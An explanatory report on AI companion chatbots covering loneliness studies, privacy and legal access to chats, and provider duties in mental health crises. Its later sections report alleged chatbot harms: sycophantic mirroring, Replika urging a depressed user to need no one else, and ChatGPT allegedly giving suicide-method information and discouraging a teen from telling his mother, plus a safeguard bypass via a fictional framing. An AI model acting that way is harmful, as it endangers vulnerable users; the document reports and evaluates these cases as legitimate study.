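Some of the best evidence for a benefit comes from De Freitas, who is also a leading critic of manipulative farewells. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), he and his colleagues report that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In *Can AI make us less lonely?*, published in To Vima, the researchers describe a week-long experiment in which about 1,100 people rated their loneliness daily on a 100-point scale. Those who talked each day to a companion the team had built reported an average fall of 16 points, and were on average 14 points less lonely than people who had no such conversations.

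These are large effects, and the team traced them mainly to people feeling heard. But De Freitas describes the relief as temporary. It recurred through a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. Any pleasant activity also looks good against a comparison group that does nothing. The comparison with another person is more impressive, but that person was a stranger, and most people do not rely on strangers for company.

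The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a later, longer experiment by its researchers. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and chatting with the AI worked no better than keeping the journal.

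Metko, summarising the experiment in the newsletter BrainPost, reports that the chatbot reduced students' negative feelings, although it did not make them less lonely. In the following week, the share of students who kept in touch with their human partner was more than double the share who kept talking to the chatbot.

De Freitas objects that the human pairs had briefly met in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker given that memory made little difference in Kirk's trial. He also suggests that talking to another student may be valuable because it can lead to a wider circle of friends. That is a real advantage of human company, though a new student has more to gain from it than a housebound widower with nobody to text.

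Surveys of established users also show that comfort from an AI companion doesn't necessarily come with less loneliness. *Self-Expansion Through AI* divided its 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected in the relationship, but general loneliness was only weakly related to group. A single survey cannot show what caused either pattern, but the results fit the idea that a companion can meet a need for closeness in the moment without changing much in the rest of someone's social life.

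De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without the app. He also cites research in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. Nobody can check what those users would otherwise have done, but even a small share of such reports is a serious reason not to treat every strong attachment as harmful.

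### What happens over a year?

Two studies have followed people for about twelve months, and neither assigned anyone to use a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

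Both sequences could be real, which would create a vicious circle. But the broader measure, which was also the more stable of the two, did not show the harmful half. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, they suspect that easy but shallow conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people.

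Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, known as social displacement, on users of Character.AI in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 adults who had used the service for more than a month, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using it. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to carry on, but those who had come mainly for companionship were not noticeably more likely to do so.

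Use had no direct link to wellbeing a year later, once the researchers took account of people's earlier wellbeing and their current use. They did find an indirect link through time spent with other people. It has two steps:

- People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person.
- People who spent one standard deviation more time with others in person had wellbeing 0.14 standard deviations higher.

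Multiplying the two associations (−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.0238) gives an estimate for this route: use that is one standard deviation more intense is associated with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and 49th percentiles of wellbeing. The estimate is small because both associations are weak. Even for use two standard deviations more intense, wellbeing would be only about 0.05 standard deviations lower.

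The average effect is small, but the effect on some users could be large. If one user in twenty accounted for all of it, the same increase in use would be associated with a drop of about half a standard deviation for each of them, which they would probably notice. The study cannot show whether the effect is concentrated in a few users or small for everyone.

The calculation also cannot show whether chatbot use, reduced in-person contact or lower wellbeing came first, because the researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey. Suppose a man's marriage ends six months after the first survey. He sees fewer people, feels worse and starts spending his evenings on Character.AI. His answers would fit the displacement path, even though his chatbot use didn't cause the loss of contact. Adjusting for his wellbeing a year earlier doesn't help, because he was still married then. The researchers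 also could not check whether in-person contact had fallen, because they had not measured it in the first survey.

Attrition adds to the uncertainty. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intense use than those who did not. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction, but it can't show what happened to the people who dropped out. Some may have become absorbed in their companions and others may have lost interest, so the true figure could be larger or smaller.

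### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they asked different questions.

| Study | People and duration | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | About 1,100 for a week | No companion | Less loneliness, without a cumulative benefit |
| UBC | 296 students for two weeks | Another student, or a journal | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
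| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults for three weeks | Word games | No effect on loneliness or social health |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults for four weeks | Warmer or colder versions | More attachment, no gain in wellbeing |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people for four weeks | Voice or text, and different topics | No effect of assigned condition; worse outcomes with heavier use |
| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 adults for a year | None assigned | Links in both directions, depending on the measure |
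| Zhang and colleagues | 439 users after a year | None assigned | Heavier use went with less human contact and lower wellbeing |

Study results differ partly because the studies last different lengths of time. The clearest benefits appear within minutes or days, when people rate how they feel after a chat. By three or four weeks, the average effect on loneliness or wellbeing is close to zero. The signs of harm come mostly from studies lasting a year, but those are also the studies without random assignment, so it is not yet known whether the harm takes a year to develop or only seems to exist because the methods are weaker.

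The results depend at least as much on what the companion is compared with. Using a companion works better than doing nothing, about as well as keeping a journal or playing a word game, and less well than texting with a fellow student. A companion may therefore help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, but it is a poor substitute for phoning a friend, and over months the friend could end up with less company too.

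Differences between users are harder to explain. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, recruited through a Chinese-language online community. They concluded that a companion intensifies its user's existing emotional state, which would explain why some people recover with its help and others deteriorate. The interviews provide rare evidence about relationships that people chose and maintained. But everyone interviewed was still in such a relationship, and almost any outcome can be attributed to amplification unless researchers have measured the user's state beforehand. When Guingrich and Graziano did measure it, the more vulnerable users, of whom there were only 31, reported no greater impact on their social lives than the others.

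There is more support for the narrower idea that AI companions are risky for people who use them intensely and have few human contacts. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes earlier research on Character.AI by Zhang's team, who worry most about this group. Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", which eases loneliness without supplying what people need over the long term. Having few human contacts could lead people to use companions more intensely, which could in turn leave them with fewer contacts. Folk and Dunn's results also hint at this.

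The type of use also matters. The worrying results come mostly from people who choose to confide in an AI for hours, rather than from those who use one for ten minutes a day at a researcher's request. Kirk's trial comes closest to linking the two kinds of use, because it shows that people more often come to want the AI more while liking it less when a warm manner is combined with personal conversations. No one yet knows whether that pattern grows into dependence over a year.

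Researchers could test this by recruiting heavy users of companions, randomly asking half of them to cut down for several months, and tracking how they feel and how much they see other people. If those who cut down saw more of their friends and felt better, that would be strong evidence that companions had been displacing human contact. Those who wanted to cut down but couldn't would be the clearest cases of dependence. Providers, who are expected to look for such harm under the UN Guiding Principles, could start sooner because they already know which users talk to a companion for five hours a night and whose use is increasing.

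## What protects the private things users tell a chatbot?

Every message to a companion passes through the provider's computers, and the provider usually keeps a copy, so it can tell which users talk to a companion for five hours a night. Human rights law protects the privacy of these conversations in general terms. Company policies, data protection law and the rules of evidence determine whether an employee may read a conversation or a judge may demand it.

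Suppose a man types to his AI companion, "I've started drinking again, and my wife doesn't know." Two years later they divorce, and both parents seek custody of the children.

### From the keyboard to an advertiser

The message goes to the provider's servers, and often on to other companies that supply the model or the storage. Luka, the US company behind Replika, told Italy's data protection authority that it kept personal data in encrypted databases on Amazon's servers, according to the authority's decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Encryption like this protects the man from thieves, but the company still has access to his words because its software has to read them to answer.

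If the app has persistent memory, it may also save a separate note that he is drinking again. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not delete a memory saved from it, so he would have to delete both. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, and OpenAI normally deletes them within 30 days. The app may also save inferences, perhaps that his marriage is in trouble, which he cannot correct unless the app shows them to him.

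Employees or contractors may read the message too. As of 2025, Google told Gemini users that human reviewers read some conversations. It said it kept the reviewed copies for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original. It advised people not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Luka told the Italian authority that people reviewed material when it evaluated its model and developed its safety filters.

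The provider may then use the message for training. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they turn the setting off. Anthropic used to leave most consumer chats out of training, but in August 2025 it asked users to choose, with permission switched on by default. If they agree, it keeps their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Luka described a narrower method, in which it could take a snippet of the conversation around a reply that a user had marked with a reaction such as "love", remove names and numbers, and shuffle it with others. Luka said that nobody could link the result to a person. That is easier to achieve with "I've started drinking again" than with a paragraph about being the only dentist in a small town. Opting out later has limited value, because a company can't easily remove one person's message from a model it has already trained.

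In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise adverts from that December. People could opt out only by not using the AI. Meta excluded topics such as health, religion and sexual orientation, and did not initially apply the change in the EU or the UK. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test adverts in ChatGPT for some American users, but would not share conversations with advertisers or show adverts near sensitive subjects such as mental health. Luka, which makes Replika, told the Italian data protection authority that it did not use conversations for advertising.

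Excluding sensitive topics would cover the man's message about drinking, if the software recognised it as sensitive. The exclusion might not cover his question a month later about renting a one-bedroom flat, because that question is about housing. But adverts for small flats on the family's shared tablet could reveal to his wife that he plans to leave.

### Trusting the companion but not the company

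Many users know that there is a company behind the chatbot. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 adults who used companion apps, ten of whom mainly used Replika. Participants felt safe with the companion partly because it didn't know anyone in their lives. One said that people tend to let secrets slip, but there was no risk of Replika telling somebody. Participants were warier of the company, and another said, "It's mostly the company behind it that gives me more privacy concerns."

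Most users felt they controlled what they typed but had very little control over what happened to it afterwards. One assumed the provider would keep a copy of anything users deleted. Several gave fake names or withheld photos, and one used a separate email address. These precautions make it harder for a stranger to identify someone from leaked data, but they would not help the man in a custody case, since his wife's lawyer already knows who he is.

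The interviews also suggest that privacy doesn't always mean keeping as little data as possible. More than one participant worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it holding too much data, because the companion's memory was part of the relationship. Others trusted the company or thought their data too dull to matter. Chiu and Foote recruited some participants through a Replika forum, and 15 interviews cannot show how common each attitude is.

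For *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) collected 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit communities over a year. They searched for terms such as "privacy policy" and "delete account", so the sample over-represents worried users. The posts are also evidence of what people believed rather than what companies did. Users' worries differed by stage. When signing up, people objected to uploading identity documents or taking selfies. Once conversations became intimate, users thought of them more like a diary and asked who could read them. Many couldn't tell training from profiling or moderation, and simply felt watched. Those who wanted to leave doubted that deletion worked.

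A privacy notice at registration comes before most users have told the companion anything they would mind losing control of. Azam and colleagues want protections at each stage of use, including real ways for users to take back what they have disclosed.

### Which setting's rules apply?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of "contextual integrity" explains why the same fact can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. It defines privacy as information moving in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than as secrecy. Whether a transfer fits those norms depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. A patient may tell his doctor about his drinking, and the doctor may tell a liver specialist. If the doctor tells a wine merchant, the new recipient and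 purpose break the norms of medicine, even though the information is the same and the patient gave it freely.

This theory is hard to apply to AI companions because the confidant and the company are not separate recipients. Someone who tells a friend a secret over the phone can trust the friend and distrust the phone company. With a companion, as Chiu and Foote point out, the apparent friend is part of the company's own system, so users cannot confide in it without also telling the company.

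It is also unclear which setting the conversation belongs to. If a companion resembles a friend, it should remember the drinking and ask about it kindly. If it resembles a diary, nobody else should read the conversation. If it is an ordinary online service, many people expect it to keep logs and show adverts. Companies can exploit this uncertainty, and if they use private chats to target adverts for long enough, users may come to expect it. Nissenbaum argues that familiarity alone does not justify a new practice, which should also serve the purposes of the setting.

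The man confided in the companion to get support, so remembering his message serves his purpose. A narrow review by staff to fix dangerous replies might serve it too, if he knew about it. Using the message to choose adverts for him does not. It is harder to say whether training does, because better models help users in general, and some of Chiu and Foote's participants were content to contribute for that reason, so the sensible rule is to ask users before training on their messages.

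### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns some of these ideas into law. Its principles include using data fairly, openly and only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for. It also covers companies outside Europe that offer services to people in the EU.

A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. The Regulation lists six, and the most relevant here are consent, the need to perform a contract, and "legitimate interest", which requires weighing the company's aims against the user's rights. Luka relied on contract to use personal data for conversations and on legitimate interest to use it for developing its model. The distinction makes sense because Replika has to process a message to answer it, but doesn't have to train on it.

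Information about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion or politics belongs to a "special category" with stricter rules. A contract is not enough to justify using it, and the provider of a commercial companion will usually need the user's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the category also covers data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation.

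Luka responded that it didn't collect special-category data, because users shared such information spontaneously and so gave explicit consent. That is hard to accept. It implies that the more impulsively people disclose something, the more firmly they consent to its use. A man who tells his companion that he is drinking again has agreed to share that with it, but has said nothing about what else the company may do with the information. If he writes about his wife's health, she may also have a claim, and she hasn't consented to anything.

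Even a clear request for consent may not give an attached user a free choice. Under the GDPR, consent isn't free if a person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may accept any new terms because refusing means losing it. Attachment alone can't invalidate consent, or nobody could agree to anything about a product they loved. Whether consent is free depends on what the company makes the user give up by refusing. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice said that users must be free to refuse data uses the service doesn't need without giving up the service altogether, although the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version. If users could refuse to have their data used for training and adverts and still keep their companion, attachment would put much less pressure on the choice. The request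 should also come from the company, outside the conversation, because users may find it harder to refuse a character they love.

The principle of data minimisation limits data to what is necessary for the purpose. With companions, this depends heavily on how the company describes the purpose, since few details are necessary for billing but almost any could be necessary for "getting to know you". In *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, told Bloomberg Government that minimising data also means not keeping it longer than needed. Some users want a companion with a long memory, so the best way to apply the principle would be to let them keep that memory and require the provider to delete the spare copies in logs and review files.

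Users can also demand that a company erase their data, for example when they withdraw consent and the company has no other basis for keeping it. This right has exceptions, including for legal claims, and it works well for chat logs but poorly for trained models.

### Italy's decision against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied these rules to a companion chatbot before it was settled what any of them meant for chatbots. In February 2023, after press reports about Replika, it ordered the app's developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked access from the country. That June, the Garante agreed to lift the order if Luka met conditions that included a clearer privacy policy and an easy way to exercise data rights.

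In its final decision, in April 2025, Garante privacy assessed the service as it stood on 2 February 2023 and found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of data. Luka's policy referred in general terms to providing the service, consent and other legal authorisation, without linking any of these to a particular use, and it gave no basis for developing the language model. Luka later produced a document that discussed the issue, but it was undated, so it could not show that Luka had considered the matter in time.

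The authority also found the policy incomplete and misleading. It was only in English, did not distinguish between using data for chatting and for model development, and did not specify how long Luka kept data. It also suggested that data went to the United States, which contradicted what Luka told the authority. The other main finding was the lack of age checks, which a later section covers. Luka did not respond to the formal notice of these allegations.

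Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the company behind the Replika chatbot, in a press release titled *AI*. Luka had fixed some problems by then, but its privacy policy was still only in English and didn't specify how long the company kept users' data, so the authority gave it thirty days to comply.

The decision addressed only whether Luka had stated its reasons. The authority opened a separate inquiry at the same time into whether those reasons were good enough, which also covers how Luka trained its model and whether it made the data anonymous. The authority's 2023 emergency order had mentioned the rule on special categories, but the published decision makes no finding on it, so Luka's theory that a spontaneous confession is explicit consent remains untested. The findings still matter to users because they can't object to a use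 of their data that nobody has told them about.

The authority's website lists a court challenge to the decision as pending. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled another of the authority's fines, a €15 million penalty against OpenAI, almost entirely on a procedural point, as PPC Land reports in *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. According to the judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the court had suspended payment a year earlier. PPC Land expects the ruling to affect how European authorities handle cross-border AI cases. Luka also raised a cross-border objection. It claimed to have a Dutch office, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge, but the Italian authority found no evidence that the office existed. The OpenAI ruling doesn't settle Luka's case, but it shows that years may pass before a large fine protects anyone.

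### When a court wants the chats

Users' conversations can end up in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see what ChatGPT produced. In June 2025 a federal judge, Sidney Stein, told OpenAI to keep preserving chat logs over its privacy objections, as Law360 reports. The order covered deleted chats, so for several months OpenAI kept conversations that users thought they had erased. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

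The publishers originally sought 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later objected to handing over all 20 million, arguing that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations. It proposed to search for those instead, but a magistrate judge refused and Judge Stein upheld her decision, as the ABA Journal reports in *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. According to the National Law Review, he called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought three safeguards were sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties could do with the logs.

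For most users the risk from that disclosure is small, since the publishers' lawyers are looking for news articles. The risk is much greater when the opponent knows the user. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), prosecutors charged the executive Bradley Heppner with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target, he used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home.

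In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the defendant's chats with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence, did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. The "work product" rule, which protects preparation for a lawsuit, did not cover the chats because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. Rakoff left open the possibility that a chatbot might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed its use.

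Rakoff also cited Stein's order for the idea that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily share with a platform. That summary is too harsh, since Stein reportedly recognized that users' privacy interests were sincere. It also treats typing to a chatbot as giving up privacy, although most people who confide in one can't use it without sharing the text with its provider.

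Other judges have been more protective of people preparing a lawsuit. A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a Michigan court in *Warner v. Gilbarco* protected the AI-assisted work of a woman representing herself. It reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an opponent, according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. A Texas business court took a similar view of ChatGPT conversations after the judge read them privately, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). Courts now disagree about whether sharing legal preparation with a chatbot gives up its protection.

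None of this protects the man who told his AI companion about his drinking. He wasn't preparing a case, so the work product rule doesn't apply, and his wife's lawyer could ask him or the provider for the chats. The judge would still have to find the chats relevant, and in a custody dispute they probably are.

### Should chatbots have a confidentiality privilege?

In an interview with The Atlantic, reported by Business Insider, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that society might create an "AI privilege" like those for doctors and lawyers. The argument for one is that people seek help more readily when they can speak freely. Someone who can't afford a therapist may confide in a chatbot instead, and a court can demand those conversations even though it couldn't demand the same disclosures made to a therapist.

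In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins accepts that this inequality is real but thinks a privilege is the wrong remedy. Courts rarely grant privileges, because each one keeps relevant evidence out of court. According to Robbins, the recognised ones protect a trusting human relationship in which the listener has an enforceable duty of secrecy, the conversation has a defined purpose, and the public benefit outweighs the lost evidence. Unlike a therapist, a chatbot has no licence that it could lose for revealing what it was told. Courts can also order the disclosure of diaries, which can be just as intimate as chatbot conversations. Robbins adds that people already confide in chatbots without a privilege, so it is uncertain whether one would make them more candid, and that litigants could hide damaging material by passing it through an AI.

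Robbins's best argument against a special rule for software is his comparison with a diary. His insistence on a human relationship is less persuasive. If confidentiality exists to let people seek help, the case for it depends on whether they need it to do so, and nobody has yet measured how many would stay silent without it. The people in Chiu and Foote's study withheld names and photos but still discussed their mental health, which somewhat supports Robbins's doubts.

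The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* observes that it is hard to justify a privilege that hides chats from a court while the provider can still study them for training or adverts. It suggests that a credible privilege might have to make providers legally or technically unable to read protected chats. OpenAI also has a stake in such a privilege, because its users' logs are evidence against it in the copyright case.

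Peter Swire, a privacy scholar, told Quartz for *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* that he would consider a privilege only where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer. Courts could apply this more easily than a privilege for all conversations, but it would leave out most companions. It would also need strict control over who may make the announcement, because a "therapist" on Character.AI promised confidentiality to one of BEUC's testers without any basis.

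Robbins prefers a statutory duty of confidentiality for sensitive uses such as mental health support. Providers would keep data only briefly by default and ask before training on sensitive conversations, and independent auditors would check that they complied. Judges could still order disclosure, but they could first read the material privately and remove anything irrelevant. This duty would protect the man more than a privilege would, because a privilege would not affect staff review, training or advertising. In his custody case, a judge might release two messages about drinking and driving and withhold two years of conversations about his marriage. Some of what he told the chatbot would still be disclosed, though it would have stayed private if he had told a therapist. A legislature that wanted to prevent this would have to decide how much evidence about children's safety to give up.

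Engineers can offer protection without new laws by running a model on the user's own device, or inside a sealed part of a server that the provider can't access. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that a company generally can't hand over what it can't access. Persistent memory and human safety review make this harder, because both may require data to leave the sealed area. Neither approach protects copies the user keeps. Heppner's documents came from a search of his home, and a court could order him to produce whatever is still on his phone.

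## What does a provider owe a user in a mental health crisis?

A provider that cannot read its users' conversations cannot tell when a user is planning suicide. At a minimum, it owes users a chatbot that doesn't encourage self-harm and that directs people in danger to someone who can help. Courts have not yet decided whether a company that fails to provide this is liable for a death. It is less clear whether the company should also read private messages and alert someone, because people who expect that may not share what they are thinking.

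### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality, sometimes with delusions) or mania (extreme energy and little need for sleep). OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. If the rates have stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 700,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap.

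These figures show how common distress is among users, not how much of it ChatGPT caused. Suicidal thoughts are common even without chatbots. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. The 0.15% includes both suicidal users whom ChatGPT persuaded to ring a friend and those whose condition it made worse. The estimates are also imprecise because, as OpenAI acknowledges, its detection system flags some people who are not in danger.

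To measure harm, researchers would need to know how users fared afterwards and how similar people fared without a chatbot. A provider could more easily publish how often its chatbot replies badly to users in crisis. OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it did not give the rate itself.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

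Bereaved families have tried to prove harm in court. In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed what her lawyers call the first wrongful-death case against an AI company in the United States. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that year at 14. She alleged that he had become romantically and sexually attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the app's design was responsible. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also criticised chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

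She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had invested heavily in the company. Her main claims were negligence and product liability. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that the product's design or lack of a warning made it defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to show carelessness.

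Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the whole case. According to Courthouse News, the company cited earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, it also argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbots produce and that the changes Garcia wanted would violate that right.

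In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the claims against Google, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Legal Newsline quotes her as saying she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech". The Free Speech Center notes that she qualified this with "at this stage" and allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

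Judge Conway left open whether the chatbot's output is speech. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. Two early summaries overstate the ruling in their titles: Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) and *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

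FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The group has reason to care about the outcome, because if chatbot output had no protection at all, a government could forbid chatbots to discuss its failings, and users would lose access to information. But protecting the output would not necessarily defeat every claim like Garcia's, because leaving out an age check or crisis alert is not an attempt to express an opinion.

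The parties settled on confidential terms before a higher court could review the ruling. As a result, no court has found that Character.AI caused Sewell's death, and other courts do not have to follow Conway's reasoning.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide that April. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. They say it sometimes urged him to get help, but also gave him information about methods, discouraged him from telling his mother and helped him draft a note. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but nobody intervened.

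The family is suing OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help them show that a safer design was available.

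OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also says that he got around its safeguards by pretending to ask about a fictional character, and that using ChatGPT for self-harm broke its terms.

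The argument about terms of use is weak from a rights-based perspective, because a person does not lose protection by breaking a rule against being in crisis. The argument about causation is much stronger. A court would have to decide what would probably have happened if ChatGPT had responded differently, and Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make that harder. Those thoughts also made him the kind of user who most needed a careful response. The number of referrals ChatGPT made is relevant but not decisive, because its other replies may have undermined them.

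The case has not reached trial. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) combined it with eleven others in February, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all. Other plaintiffs in the combined cases allege in a petition that ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, sycophancy and constant availability fostered dependency. In Kirk's research trial, however, memory made little difference to attachment.

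*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen such lawsuits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could last years. In the latest reported step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead it for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October to earlier claims against Meta.

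In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That request is fair, and the same caution applies to OpenAI's own account.

### How do chatbots respond to users in distress?

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested two companion apps with simulated users. They created nine personas with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), an eating disorder or an "incel" identity (incels are an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them). A clinical psychologist picked the most suitable description of each persona, and a language model played the part. Each persona first chatted about its life for about 40 exchanges to give the app some history to draw on. It then went through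 risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each.

Another language model classified 15.2% of Replika's replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's as harmful. Replika's rate depended heavily on the scenario.

| Simulated user's situation | Harmful replies from Replika |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder: compensating for having eaten | 62.5% |
| PTSD: drinking or taking drugs to cope | 56.2% |
| Depression: withdrawing from people | 46.9% |
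| Incel: violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Depression: passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Depression: active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Anxiety: all four scenarios | 0% |

Replika did best when a persona spoke openly about suicide and much worse when the danger was less obvious. It told a depressed persona who was withdrawing from people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." About 91% of its replies supported or mirrored what the persona had said, and only 1.4% set a boundary. When a persona said they intended to do something dangerous, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. A safeguard triggered only by mentions of suicide would miss most of these failures.

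The exact percentages are uncertain because each scenario figure is based on about 30 replies or fewer. The judging model's decisions matched human judgments on 86.8% of a sample, but a model that never flagged anything would have matched about 85% if the sample was typical. The researchers also recorded only whether a reply was harmful, so a harmful-reply rate of zero doesn't mean that Replika referred anyone to a helpline. Real users may also say things that a simulated user would not.

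Tests that ask a chatbot a single question are simpler to run but miss how conversations develop. Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND, who led a study of chatbots' answers about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that innocuous conversations "can evolve in various directions". He also said it is ambiguous whether chatbots provide treatment, advice or companionship. That ambiguity affects what providers owe users, since people expect a therapist to recognise danger that a friend might miss.

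OpenAI tests its assistant on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 it reported that its updated model met the company's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the version released that August. On conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose these hard cases to provoke mistakes, so the August model would have failed less often with ordinary users who had such symptoms. Even so, the company had released a model that fell short of its standards in most of the test conversations about severe symptoms.

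The company's own software produced those scores. Clinicians also compared the new model with the older GPT-4o and found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm. They agreed on 71% to 77% of ratings, which suggests that some replies have no clearly correct rating.

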